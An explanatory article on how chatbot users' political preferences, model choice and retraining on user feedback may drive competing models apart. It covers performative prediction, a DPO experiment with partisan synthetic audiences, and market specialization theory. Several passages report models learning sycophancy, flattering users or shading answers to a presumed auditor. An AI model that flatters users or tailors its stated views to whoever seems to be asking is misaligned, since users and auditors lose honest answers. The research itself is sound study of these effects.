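# How users' preferences and AI models' values shape each other under market competition

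## How choosing, using and retraining AI models form a loop

Many people now ask chatbots political and moral questions. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large collections of writing. Several companies compete for chatbot users. They often release new versions, and some train the new version partly on users' reactions to the old one. Users' views can therefore affect which model they choose, the model can affect their views, and their reactions can affect what the next model says. Researchers disagree about what this leads to, and no published study appears to have observed the whole loop in deployed systems.

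### One turn of the loop

Suppose Ana, who leans left on economic questions, asks two chatbots whether her city should cap rents. Chatbot A emphasizes the security of tenants, while chatbot B emphasizes the risk that caps will slow new building. Ana finds A more sensible and keeps using it. This is an example of *sorting*, in which users with different views choose different models. Price, speed or skill at coding may matter more to most people, but some sorting will still occur if political fit decides the choice for a few.

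Ana mildly favoured rent caps at first, but after some months of A's arguments she favours them strongly. This change is *influence* if the conversations caused it, but an outside observer would see the same change if the cause were a quarrel with her landlord. During those months, Ana also rated some of A's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A's developer trains the next version on such ratings from all of A's users, and the new version favours tenants slightly more. This is *adaptation*, a change in a model's behaviour that comes from training on its users' feedback. Meanwhile, B has been trained on feedback from the people who preferred B. The next time Ana compares the two chatbots, they differ more than before, and political fit matters more in her choice.

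The loop can work without all three links. Even if nobody ever changes their mind, sorting and adaptation can still make A and B diverge. If A has no competitor, users can't sort, but A and its users can still change each other through influence and adaptation. Any link may also be too weak to matter. Users may care little about politics when they pick a model, conflicting feedback may cancel out in training, or developers may train on feedback from all users together (*pooling*), as Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*.

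### How users' reactions enter training

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include correctness, safety and agreement with the company's written rules. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another signal.

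The developer decides how much such a signal counts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked for Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart to an answer, and do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. The team trained a model to predict how likely an answer was to receive a heart, then used that prediction as one of three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 percent, with some loss of helpfulness. These rare reactions therefore changed how the model answered everyone, though the users who react may not resemble the rest.

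Not every developer trains models directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained directly on those reactions would learn to flatter. The developers used predicted reactions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

Feedback may also come from someone choosing between two answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains a model directly on such pairs. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and it needs no separate model to predict rewards. DPO always compares the model being trained with a fixed reference copy, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this pulls the model back toward the copy. If most of A's users prefer the answer that favours tenants, DPO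 will shift A toward such answers, but the pull limits how far.

Users' preferences can also influence which model people get without further training. Before a release, OpenAI tries the candidate version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI uses these results to choose among finished versions, and the effect on the model Ana uses next may be much the same as if it had trained on those preferences.

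We can only say that A has moved if we can measure its position. Here, a model's *values* are the positions its answers express on political and moral questions, as measured by tests, whether or not the model has any inner convictions. A common test gives the model multiple-choice questions from opinion polls and compares its answers with those of groups such as Democrats and Republicans. Two models can differ on many questions without one being consistently to the left of the other, so Törnberg and colleagues count the differing answers and measure their political direction separately. Results also change with the wording of the instructions, so a small gap between two models on one version of a test is weak evidence that their values differ.

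### Models that change their own data

The general theory of such loops is *performative prediction*, which studies models whose use changes the data they are later trained on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the field. In its opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant will default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts can instead make themselves less accurate, since drivers crowd onto roads forecast to be clear.

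Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model, writing D(θ) for the distribution that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. For a chatbot, D(θ) would describe the views and reactions of people who have been using that chatbot. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point z. Two notions of a good model that agree when the distribution is fixed can differ when it depends on θ.

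- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if θ_S minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ_S). The developer holds the data fixed, tries every alternative, and finds none better. Retraining returns the same model.
- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if θ_O minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ). Here the data move with each alternative, so the comparison includes the effects of putting that alternative into use.

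An "optimal" model minimizes the developer's loss, but it may not be good for users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that result from deploying a stable model never contradict it.

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable point depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters θ move by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. If the deployed model changes by a distance d, the data move by at most εd, the slope of the loss shifts by at most βεd, and the best-fitting model moves by at most βεd/γ. When ε is below γ/β, the best-fitting model therefore moves by less than d. Each round of retraining then shrinks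 the remaining error, and the process settles on a single stable point from any start. Above this threshold, Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never settles, though other systems may still settle.

A small example shows both regimes. Let θ be the position of a model's answers on a scale where 0 is neutral, and suppose users' average view while using the model is 0.2 + εθ. Each retraining sets θ to that average. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is ε = 1.

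If ε = 0.5 and the model starts at 0, users average 0.2, so the first retraining moves the model to 0.2. That raises the users' average to 0.3, and the next retraining moves the model to 0.3. The next values are 0.35 and 0.375, with each step closing half the remaining distance to 0.4, where the model matches the users' average and both stop moving. In general, this resting point is 0.2/(1 − ε). With ε = 1.1, the model moves to 0.2, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.93, and the steps keep growing. Real opinion scales have ends, so in practice a runaway would presumably leave the model and its users stuck at an extreme.

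At 0.4, the model is accurate in the sense that it matches what its users think. Comparing the model with its current users can't show that they would have been at 0.2 without it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a related general result that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence events, but are often undesirable.

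However, the loop's long-run effect depends on how the model influences people. The example assumes that the model shifts people's views by εθ, whatever they already think. Suppose instead that people move part of the way toward the model, to (1 − w) × 0.2 + wθ, with w between 0 and 1. The resting point is then 0.2 for every w below 1, so retraining brings everybody back to where they would have stood without the model. Proof that chatbots move their users would therefore not settle whether the loop distorts views in the long run. We would also need to know whether a model that agrees with people makes them more extreme than itself or only draws them toward its own position.

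Developers can also damp the feedback by penalizing answers far from zero, a form of *regularization*. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies the same recursion in general form and calls the part that does not depend on the model (here 0.2) the stable signal. A penalty of strength δ changes the resting point to 0.2/(1 + δ − ε). With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, retraining now settles at 0.5, which has the right sign but is two and a half times the stable signal. Hardt also shows that developers can calculate the strength of the feedback from two retrainings. In the first run above, the model moved by 0.2 and then by 0.1, so ε = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and a developer could then recover the stable signal of 0.2. This works only if the model's influence stays constant from one version to the next, which seems doubtful for chatbots.

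In the example so far, the stable model is also the optimal one. The two differ when a model's influence makes people easier to predict. Adapting a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose that 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another support some policy. A model guesses 50 percent plus θ for the first group and 50 percent minus θ for the second, and each guess moves actual support by a fifth of θ in the same direction. Retraining settles on guesses of 75 and 25 percent, which match actual support. The optimal guesses are about 83 and 17 percent. These overshoot actual support, which is then about 77 and 23 percent, but more lopsided groups are easier to predict, and this improves accuracy by more than the overshoot reduces it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning what people already want. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside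 the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal ones. Plain retraining isn't designed to find gains from steering, but a developer who chooses between versions by how users behave after release might find them unintentionally.

The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when it comes into use. But Ana's opinions in June depend on what she read in May. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences carry over from round to round. In this setting, if the AI model trains only on outputs that users picked, an item with a large enough early lead comes to dominate both the model and its users' tastes. Training on a large enough share of outside data in each round removes this dependence on the starting point.

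### Different people, or the same people changed

Suppose that A has a hundred users, sixty at +1 on some question and forty at −1, so their average is 0.2. A year later the average is 0.4. This could be because ten users at −1 left for B and ten people at +1 replaced them, or because the same hundred users stayed and ten of them moved from −1 to +1. If feedback follows opinion, A's developer receives the same data in both cases and trains the same model. But the cases are very different for the public, because nobody's view changed in the first.

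*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) names these cases separately. A *sampling* feedback loop, which fits sorting, changes who appears in the data, as when non-native speakers stop using a product that serves them badly. An *individual* feedback loop, which fits influence, changes the people themselves. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, make a related distinction between a shift in the mix of cases, as happens with sorting, and a shift in how a given kind of case turns out.

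Sorting affects a chatbot's retraining only to the extent that the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, while influence does not depend on this condition. In Hardt's analysis, a change in the mix of cases leaves the retrained model exactly as it was, because the model fits a separate answer to each kind of case and some of each kind remain in the data. Sorting would likewise have no effect on a chatbot that gave each type of user a separate answer, as long as some users of each type remained.

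Researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell the two apart. This still doesn't establish that a chatbot influenced them, because people also change their minds for other reasons. Randomly assigning people to chatbots is the cleanest way to address this.

### What the loop might produce

Each possible outcome corresponds to a different measurement.

| Outcome | What one would measure |
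|---|---|
| Fragmentation | The distance between models' values grows from version to version, and their audiences differ politically |
| Polarization | The distance between groups of people grows in their own views |
| Convergence | Differences shrink among users, among models, or between the two |
| Capture | Users end up where the model or its developer stood, and comparable people without the model do not |
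| Lock-in | One belief becomes dominant and holds up against contrary evidence |
| Weak loop | Models and people change about as much as they would have without the loop |

Fragmentation concerns models and polarization concerns people, and either can occur alone. Models A and B may drift apart because they learn from separate audiences, even if nobody in those audiences changes their mind. Conversely, if there were only one chatbot and it agreed with whoever was asking, it could push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. Capture is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing what users would have thought without the model's influence. The worked example that settles at 0.4 is not capture, because the model began at 0 and the loop exaggerated a leaning that the users already had.

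Four views of where the loop leads differ mainly over which links are strong. In the first, people choose models by their politics and each model learns from its own users, so the models diverge as their audiences do. In the second, models and users learn from each other until nearly everyone holds the same beliefs, whichever model they use. In the third, models change the preferences they are trained on, so users end up with the values that a model or its developer already held. In the fourth, competition and the many other influences on people's opinions keep the loop too weak to matter.

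## The view that models drift apart with their audiences

In a September 2026 preprint, Törnberg and colleagues make the most detailed case that competing models will drift apart. They argue that three conditions together produce a self-reinforcing process, which they call the *centrifugal alignment spiral*: people with different politics choose different models, training on their feedback pushes the models apart politically, and those differences affect which model people choose next.

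As with Ana's two chatbots, a small initial difference is enough for models to drift apart, even if every developer is only trying to please its customers. Outsiders might not notice for some time, since people talk to chatbots in private and companies disclose little about how they use feedback in training.

The idea that people will pick an AI system that agrees with them is older than the spiral account. A Manhattan Institute report warned that if AI systems came to have diverse political preferences, users might seek out the ones that reinforce what they already believe. The warning takes that diversity as given, whereas in the spiral users' own choices create most of it.

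Törnberg and colleagues rely on a companion experiment for the first condition, in which Democrats and Republicans chose different models even when they earned money for accuracy. Their new experiments address the second condition.

### Training copies of a model on partisan feedback

The team started from three open models of different sizes, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and 10 percent Republican, and the other from an audience with the proportions reversed.

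The audiences were synthetic and based on OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys that records what share of Democrats and of Republicans chose each answer to a multiple-choice question. The team took the 500 training questions on which the parties differed most and had the original model write eight responses to each. They then drew 50 synthetic users per question in the 90/10 proportions. Each user always preferred the response whose option was most popular in their party and rejected the one whose option was least popular. The team used these pairs for DPO training. Both copies saw the same questions and responses, so the intended difference between them was the audience.

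The test used 160 other questions, also with large gaps between the parties, and the prompts contained no hint of the user's politics. On average across five runs from scratch, the two copies of a model gave different answers to 40.9 percent of the questions for Qwen, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS and 12.1 percent for Mistral. When the team trained Qwen and Mistral with a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the copies differed on only 3 to 4 percent. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how hard a developer trains on feedback, which outsiders don't know for commercial models.

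Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, shows why counting differing answers is not enough. He trained one copy of a larger Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, but both moved away from the original model in similar ways. Both supported gun rights more than before, and both also supported abortion. A count of changed answers would have shown a large political effect despite the lack of a partisan pattern. Terry suspects that some of this change was noise from models that had become less coherent.

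To measure direction, Törnberg and colleagues define the political margin of an answer a as

m(a) = (share of Democrats who chose a) − (share of Republicans who chose a).

An answer's margin is the share of Democrats who favour it minus the share of Republicans who do. The directional gap on a question is the margin of the Democratic-trained copy's answer minus the margin of the Republican-trained copy's answer. For example, if 60 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans favour stricter rules, that answer's margin is 0.35. If 30 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans favour the current rules, that answer's margin is −0.25. The gap is then 0.60 if the Democratic-trained copy picks stricter rules and the Republican-trained copy picks the current ones, and zero if both pick the same answer.

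The average gap had the expected sign in every run of every model. This is better evidence than the raw counts, because random changes would sometimes have produced the opposite sign. But the gap was small, averaging roughly 0.02 to 0.05 under the stronger training, as implied by the figures the team later uses to calibrate its simulation. If every answer on which the Qwen copies differed had been as partisan as the example above, their average gap would have been about 0.25. Most of the differences must therefore have been between options that the two parties support about equally, or have cancelled out. The test also records only one answer per question from each copy, so a slight shift on a question where the model was nearly undecided counts as a full change of answer.

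Such answers may also not reflect a model's own position. Political questionnaires usually place leading models on the left, but *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) connects this finding to models' tendency to adapt to whoever seems to be asking. If a questionnaire sounds as though an academic wrote it, some of the measured slant may come from the model adapting its answers to an academic. This should matter less when comparing two copies, since both answer the same questionnaire. However, training could have changed how a copy responds to that presumed academic, in which case the copies might differ less when an ordinary user asks.

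### Transfer to other issues, and the effect of pooling

Feedback on taxes may also change a model's answers on other topics, which would spread fragmentation beyond the topics that people rate. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by removing one issue area at a time from the training questions, then testing only on that area. The four areas were foreign policy, government and media, economic policy and welfare, and culture and immigration. For some models, the copies still differed on the area they had received no feedback on. The size and political direction of the differences varied with the model, the area and the wording of the prompt. Some tests were also very small. Foreign policy had only eight usable questions, so one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 percentage points.

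Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found much clearer transfer with a different kind of training. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers leaned either right or left but were dry, academic and factually defensible. The right-leaning version moved right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday matters such as food and holidays, while the left-leaning version moved left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The shifts were smaller when the training answers had the tone of an ordinary chatbot, which is closer to what users rate. The model also learned by imitating complete answers, which give it far more information per example than a thumbs-up does. The experiment shows that training on economics can shift a large commercial model's political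 opinions on other topics. It is still unknown whether ordinary feedback is strong enough to do this.

Törnberg and colleagues also tried the most obvious remedy, gradually replacing the partisan feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population. They used an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The share of questions that the copies answered differently fell from 31.9 percent with fully separate audiences to 3.8 percent with fully pooled feedback. In a related test, they kept the audiences and questions the same but increased the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 50. The copies moved further apart, although the additional users only repeated preferences of the same kind.

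Each of these conditions was run only once, on one very small model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the pooled condition gives a rough estimate of how much two copies differ by chance. This is hard to tell from the main experiment, which had no pairs of copies trained on separate samples from the same audience. The fully pooled copies were such a pair, and they differed on only 3.8 percent of questions. If this carries over to the larger models, chance explains little of the 40.9 percent for Qwen, but possibly a fair part of the 12.1 percent for Mistral.

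Pooling is easier in an experiment than in a market. One company can balance the feedback from its own users, but this doesn't help much if most of its users are on one side and most of a rival's are on the other. Companies would then have to share reference data or agree on common standards, but each has a commercial reason to guard its data and cater to its existing customers. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences the common pool should represent.

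### The simulation

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models to see what happens when people choose and models learn repeatedly. Each user i has a political position x_i between −1 (left) and 1 (right), which never changes. Half of these positions come from a bell curve centred on −0.4 and half from one centred on 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.25. Each model m has a position z_m on the same scale. The models start close to zero, with random differences of about 0.075. Each round has three steps.

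First, users choose. The appeal of model m to user i is

U_im = −α|x_i − z_m| + ρ·(1 if user i chose m in the previous round, otherwise 0),

and the probability that the user picks m is exp(U_im) divided by the sum of exp(U_ik) over all models k. The parameter α sets how much political fit matters, and ρ is a loyalty bonus, which is zero in the main simulations. If α and ρ are both zero, everyone picks at random. Now take α = 4 and just two models, at −0.05 and 0.05. A user at 0.4 is 0.45 away from the first and 0.35 away from the second, and picks the second about 60 percent of the time.

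Second, users give feedback. User i's feedback is x_i plus random noise, so on average users report their own positions. Let f_m be the average feedback from the users who chose m.

Third, the models learn:

new z_m = z_m + η(f_m − z_m) − λz_m.

The parameter η sets how far a model moves toward its audience in one round, and λ sets how strongly training pulls it back toward a neutral baseline at zero. In the two-model example, the model at 0.05 gets about 60 percent of the right-leaning users and 40 percent of the left-leaning ones, so its average feedback is about 0.08. With the main settings of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, it moves outward by 0.0015 and back by 0.0005, and ends the round at 0.051. The other model moves to −0.051, so users have a slightly larger difference to respond to in the next round.

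In the main simulations, with α = 4, these small steps add up over 100 rounds until both the models and their audiences are clearly separated. A model's final position depends largely on its initial one (the correlation is 0.974), so a model that starts slightly to the left of its rivals nearly always finishes to their left.

The team then changed one part of the process at a time. When they shuffled the feedback among users before it reached the models, people still sorted by politics, but most of the differentiation between models disappeared. Giving every model the population's average feedback had a similar effect. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the separation, and adding loyalty increased it. The shuffling test is the most informative because it removes only the link between a model and its own audience, leaving each user's choice rule and the overall mix of feedback intact. Its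 result indicates that sorting alone doesn't make models diverge in the simulation.

Whether a simulation like this produces a spiral depends on the values chosen for its parameters. The team used the fine-tuning experiment to set η. A 90/10 audience has an average position of 0.32 in their population, so two models with opposite 90/10 audiences should separate by 0.64η in one round. Setting this equal to the measured directional gap gives η of 0.017 to 0.019 for the gentler training and 0.038 to 0.070 for the stronger. Converting answers to positions this way is rough, because a difference of 0.05 in how popular an answer is with each party isn't the same as a distance of 0.05 on a political scale. The method also treats one round as an entire fine-tuning run, and Törnberg and colleagues don't claim that a round matches any period of time or any real release.

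Törnberg and colleagues estimated α from the companion experiment, where the gap between the parties in how often they chose a model was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in a later one that rewarded accuracy. If two models sit at −d and d, the simulation predicts a gap of tanh(αd), so α is approximately atanh(gap)/d. The experiment didn't measure d, the political distance that participants perceived, so they tried 0.05 and 0.10. The larger gap gives an α of about 4 when d is 0.05 and 2 when d is 0.10, while the smaller gap gives about 2 and 1. The main simulations use the highest of these four estimates.

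### When small differences grow

Törnberg and colleagues find the boundary between growth and decline by running the simulation for many combinations of parameters. The calculation below estimates it by hand from the published equations. This calculation is not from the preprint, and it holds only while the models are still close together.

Suppose that the models average zero and one of them sits a small distance δ to the right. For nearly every right-leaning user, this model is closer than the average model by δ, and for nearly every left-leaning user it is further away by δ. With no loyalty bonus, right-leaning users are then more likely to choose it by a factor of about 1 + αδ, and left-leaning users less likely by a factor of about 1 − αδ. If the population is balanced, the average position of the model's audience is therefore αδ·E|x|, where E|x| is the average distance of users from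 the centre. Putting this into the learning equation gives

new δ = δ·[1 + η(α·E|x| − 1) − λ].

The difference grows when the bracket is greater than 1, which means

α·E|x| > 1 + λ/η.

The left side is the ratio of the audience's lean to the model's. If a model leans 0.05 to the right and its audience leans 0.08, the ratio is 1.6. When the ratio is above 1, feedback pulls the model outward, but the model drifts only if the ratio exceeds 1 by enough to overcome the pull back to the baseline. This condition does not depend on the number of models.

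In the simulated population, E|x| is about 0.41. With η = 0.05, the models separate if α is above about 2.9 when λ = 0.01, or above about 4.9 when λ = 0.05. The main setting, α = 4, lies between these thresholds, so the stronger regularization stops the spiral. At α = 2, small differences shrink for both values of λ. Without loyalty, the spiral cannot start at any level of responsiveness if α is below about 2.4, because even a model that copied its audience perfectly would move inward.

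Even where differences grow, they grow slowly. At α = 4 and λ = 0.01, the gap increases by about 2 percent per round at first and takes over 30 rounds to double. It eventually stops growing. With only two models, under the same equations, they settle at about −0.26 and 0.26. By then about 85 percent of each model's users come from its own side, so sorting can't make the audiences much more extreme. Since the two groups of users are centred on −0.4 and 0.4, each model ends up more moderate than its typical supporter.

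If people tend to return to the model they used last, a small political preference affects today's choice both directly and through the habit formed by earlier choices. In the companion experiment, 71 percent of participants chose the same model again, which corresponds to ρ = 1.99 with four models. Including this loyalty in the calculation makes users' choices respond about 1.6 times as strongly to political differences and lowers the threshold from 2.9 to about 1.8.

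| Choice gap between parties | Assumed d | Implied α | Without loyalty | With loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.0 | Differences shrink | Differences shrink |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.1 | Differences shrink | Differences grow |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.0 | Differences shrink | Differences grow |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.0 | Differences grow | Differences grow |

All rows use η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. The last column probably overstates the case for a spiral. People may return to a model because they like its brand, quality or politics, and if they return for its politics, the loyalty bonus counts that preference twice. Törnberg and colleagues leave loyalty out of their main simulations for a similar reason. But habit surely plays some part in real markets, so the column without loyalty probably understates the case for a spiral.

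The table also shows why evidence of sorting alone can't settle the question. A choice gap of 19.9 points leads to separation without loyalty if people saw the models as 0.05 from the centre, but to the opposite if they saw them as 0.10 from it. If it takes a large difference between models to produce a given amount of sorting, the audiences lean less than the models do, and their feedback pulls the models back together. The models spiral apart only if people react strongly to small differences. Testing this would require measuring, in the same experiment, how far apart users think the models are and which ones they choose.

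The regularization parameter, λ, is equally uncertain. The fine-tuning experiment gives some basis for η, but neither λ = 0.01 nor λ = 0.05 is based on a measurement, and changing from one to the other reverses the main result. Real developers also have their own baseline, which may be a written policy and need not be neutral. A slant shared by all models wouldn't start the process by itself, since the condition depends on differences between models.

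### Whether real users would behave this way

The 90/10 audiences are far more one-sided than anything in the choice data. With equally large parties, a choice gap of 19.9 points means that about 60 percent of a model's partisan users come from one side, and a gap of 10.3 points means about 55 percent. In the simulated population, a 60/40 audience averages 0.08, compared with 0.32 for a 90/10 audience, so it pushes a model only a quarter as hard. Törnberg and colleagues say that they chose extreme audiences to make the effect visible, not to estimate its current size. Their simulation allows for milder audiences but assumes that a model's response shrinks in proportion, and they report no fine-tuning runs at 60/40 to test this. The 90/10 experiment is therefore better evidence of what would happen late in a spiral, when the audiences have already separated, than of whether a spiral would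 begin.

The synthetic users are also unusually consistent. Every synthetic Democrat likes whatever Democrats as a group like most, whereas real Democrats disagree with one another and often reward an answer for being clear, kind or short, so we expect real feedback to contain a weaker political signal. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how much weaker in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then used DPO to train copies of seven models on either liberals' or conservatives' ratings. The copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness. The two sets of copies did not differ significantly in toxicity, a quality this feedback had not trained them on.

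So real people's ratings can make models differ according to the raters' politics, but here the difference was modest and didn't spread between emotional awareness and toxicity. This only partly answers the objection. Neither trait is a political position, so the lack of spread is weak evidence about whether feedback on taxes would alter answers on immigration. The two groups of raters also didn't overlap politically, which is a sharper contrast than a 90/10 split. The result gives some reason to expect that ordinary feedback would move models less than the synthetic feedback did. A direct test would train models on real partisans' ratings of political answers.

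Another limitation is that the simulated users never change their minds. The spiral can occur without models influencing users, but a model's audience can then become more one-sided only by gaining some users and losing others. The initial spread of opinion therefore limits how far the models can move. If using a model also drew people toward its views, or made them more extreme, that limit could tighten or disappear.

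The simulation also gives each model the same position for every user. A real model may learn to answer Democrats and Republicans differently, as some models did in an exploratory experiment by the same team. This could keep both groups using the same model and weaken the spiral, though they would still get different information.

The third condition is the least tested part of the argument. Participants in the companion experiment chose among existing AI systems, which differ in style, quality and much else besides politics. Nobody has asked people to choose between the copies that partisan feedback produced. The average directional gap is 0.05 or less, so most users might not notice the difference in ordinary conversation, especially if they rarely ask about politics. They might still notice a few striking answers on issues they care about, which an average could hide.

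The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. But a small change to their instructions led many of the models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. This is a problem for the spiral. If neutrality attracts people from both sides, a model that drifts toward its current audience loses potential customers, so its developer has a reason to correct the drift. In the simulation, by contrast, a right-leaning user always prefers the model closest to their own position, and a neutral answer has no appeal of its own.

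Törnberg and colleagues propose an experiment to fill this gap, in which people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without knowing which is which. If Democrats and Republicans chose alike, differences of this size would be too small to keep the spiral going, at least in people's first encounters with a model. If they chose differently, researchers could put the size of the difference into the threshold, along with a measure of how far apart the copies seemed to them.

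## Why models that learn only from their own users specialize

The spiral that Törnberg and colleagues describe doesn't depend on politics. Machine learning researchers have studied the same kind of process among services that recommend films or restaurants. If people choose the service that predicts their tastes best, and each service learns only from its own users, the services tend to become good at serving different people.

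### How small advantages divide a market

In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) simulated competing models that use the same learning method and start with small random samples of data. Users arrive one at a time. Every model makes a prediction for the user, who picks one model, and only that model receives the user's data and the correct answer. Users needn't know the correct answer in advance, but past experience may give them a hint. They are e^α times as likely to pick a model that predicted correctly as one that didn't, so α corresponds to sensitivity to political fit in the spiral.

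When users choose at random (α = 0), the models perform about equally. When users were about 3,000 times as likely to pick a correct model as an incorrect one (α = 8), four neural networks that recognize hand postures became good at different postures and poor at most others. The differences began by chance. If one model's starting sample makes it slightly better at recognizing fists, it attracts more users with that need, and their data improve it further. Among eight models trained on data about adults' incomes, one came to predict better for men and another for women.

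Specialization made the average model less accurate for the population as a whole. But well-informed users still got better predictions, because they could pick a model that suited them. Adding competitors helped only up to a point (16 in one of the posture simulations), after which each model had too little data. Ginart and colleagues also prove that in some cases of linear regression with perfectly informed users, four competing models average at least 1.6 times a single model's error on the whole population. When users are less well informed, the increase in error that the researchers can prove shrinks as the models start with more data. This is some reason to expect language models to specialize less, because they start from vast, overlapping collections of text. But in the partisan training experiment, feedback on only 500 questions changed many answers.

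*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies where such markets settle, using a population divided into groups with different needs. Each group gradually shifts its use toward the models that make smaller errors for it. Each developer adjusts its model to reduce the average error among its current users, without knowing which group anyone belongs to.

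Suppose two equally large groups have ideal models at −1 and 1, and error is the squared distance from the ideal. Two models at 0, each with half of each group, could stay there if nothing disturbed them. But if model A happens to get 51 percent of the left group and 49 percent of the right group, retraining moves A to −0.02 and B to 0.02. The left group's error is now 0.96 with A and 1.04 with B, so more of the left group moves to A, and A moves further left. Eventually A is at −1, B is at 1, and each group is entirely with one model.

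Dean and colleagues show that this holds generally when the error curves are convex and both sides keep reducing their errors as far as they can. The proof tracks users' total error. Users lower it when they switch to a better model, and developers lower it when they retrain on their current users. Neither step can raise the total, so it acts as a *potential*, a single quantity that the whole market reduces. A state can be stable only at a local minimum of this total, and these minima are nearly always *segmented*, meaning that each group uses just one model. A group can stay split between two models only if both are already ideal for it, and a tiny change in its needs would end the split.

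In a simulation with California census data, three models predicted commuting times for six racial groups. Each group started out spread almost evenly across the models and ended up using only one. No user or developer in the simulation preferred segregation.

This result has no threshold like the one in the political simulation, where small differences die out if users aren't sensitive enough. In that simulation, a small difference between models only slightly tilts users' choices in each round, however long the difference lasts. In Dean and colleagues' main example, a group shifts a little further toward the better model every round, so a small but lasting advantage eventually attracts the whole group. Chatbot users would fit this example better if they kept comparing models and gradually switched than if most of them tried one or two and stopped looking.

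Segmentation can be good for users, since each group gets a model fitted to it, but the market may also get stuck in a bad arrangement. Suppose, following an example by Dean and colleagues, that three groups make up 45, 45 and 10 percent of users and have ideal models at 0, 1 and 5. The lowest average squared error that two models can achieve is 0.225, with one model at 0.5 serving both large groups and the other at 5 serving the small group. If one model starts with only the first group and the other with the remaining two, they settle at 0 and about 1.73. No user wants to switch, yet the average squared error is 1.31, and over 80 percent of it falls on the smallest group.

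### Loyal users and the overspecialization trap

Many people stay with a familiar product even when another would suit them better. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, therefore assume that a share τ of choices goes to a favourite that never changes, and the rest to whichever model has the lowest error for that user. After each choice, the chosen model takes a small training step on that user's data. Here the potential is the average over all users of

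τ·(error of the user's favourite) + (1 − τ)·(error of the user's best model).

Training lowers this quantity on average, and the models settle if they stay within bounds and the training steps shrink toward zero at a suitable rate.

However, the potential counts only the errors that users experience, so a model's errors for people who never use it add nothing to the total, however large they are. Narang and colleagues prove that when τ is above one half, there are cases in which one model ends up arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a single model could have served everyone well. They call this the *overspecialization trap*. The proof doesn't cover τ of exactly one half, where users can be indifferent in a way that it doesn't rule out.

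Their proof uses two groups. For example, suppose that 1 percent of users are in a small group and 99 percent in a large one. Each user has a number x, which averages zero and has a variance of 1 in both groups. The right prediction is 9x for the small group and −x for the large group, but a model can only predict θx, with the same θ for everyone. Its average squared error is (9 − θ)² in the small group and (−1 − θ)² in the large one. The best single model has θ = −0.9 and an error of 0.99 over the whole population.

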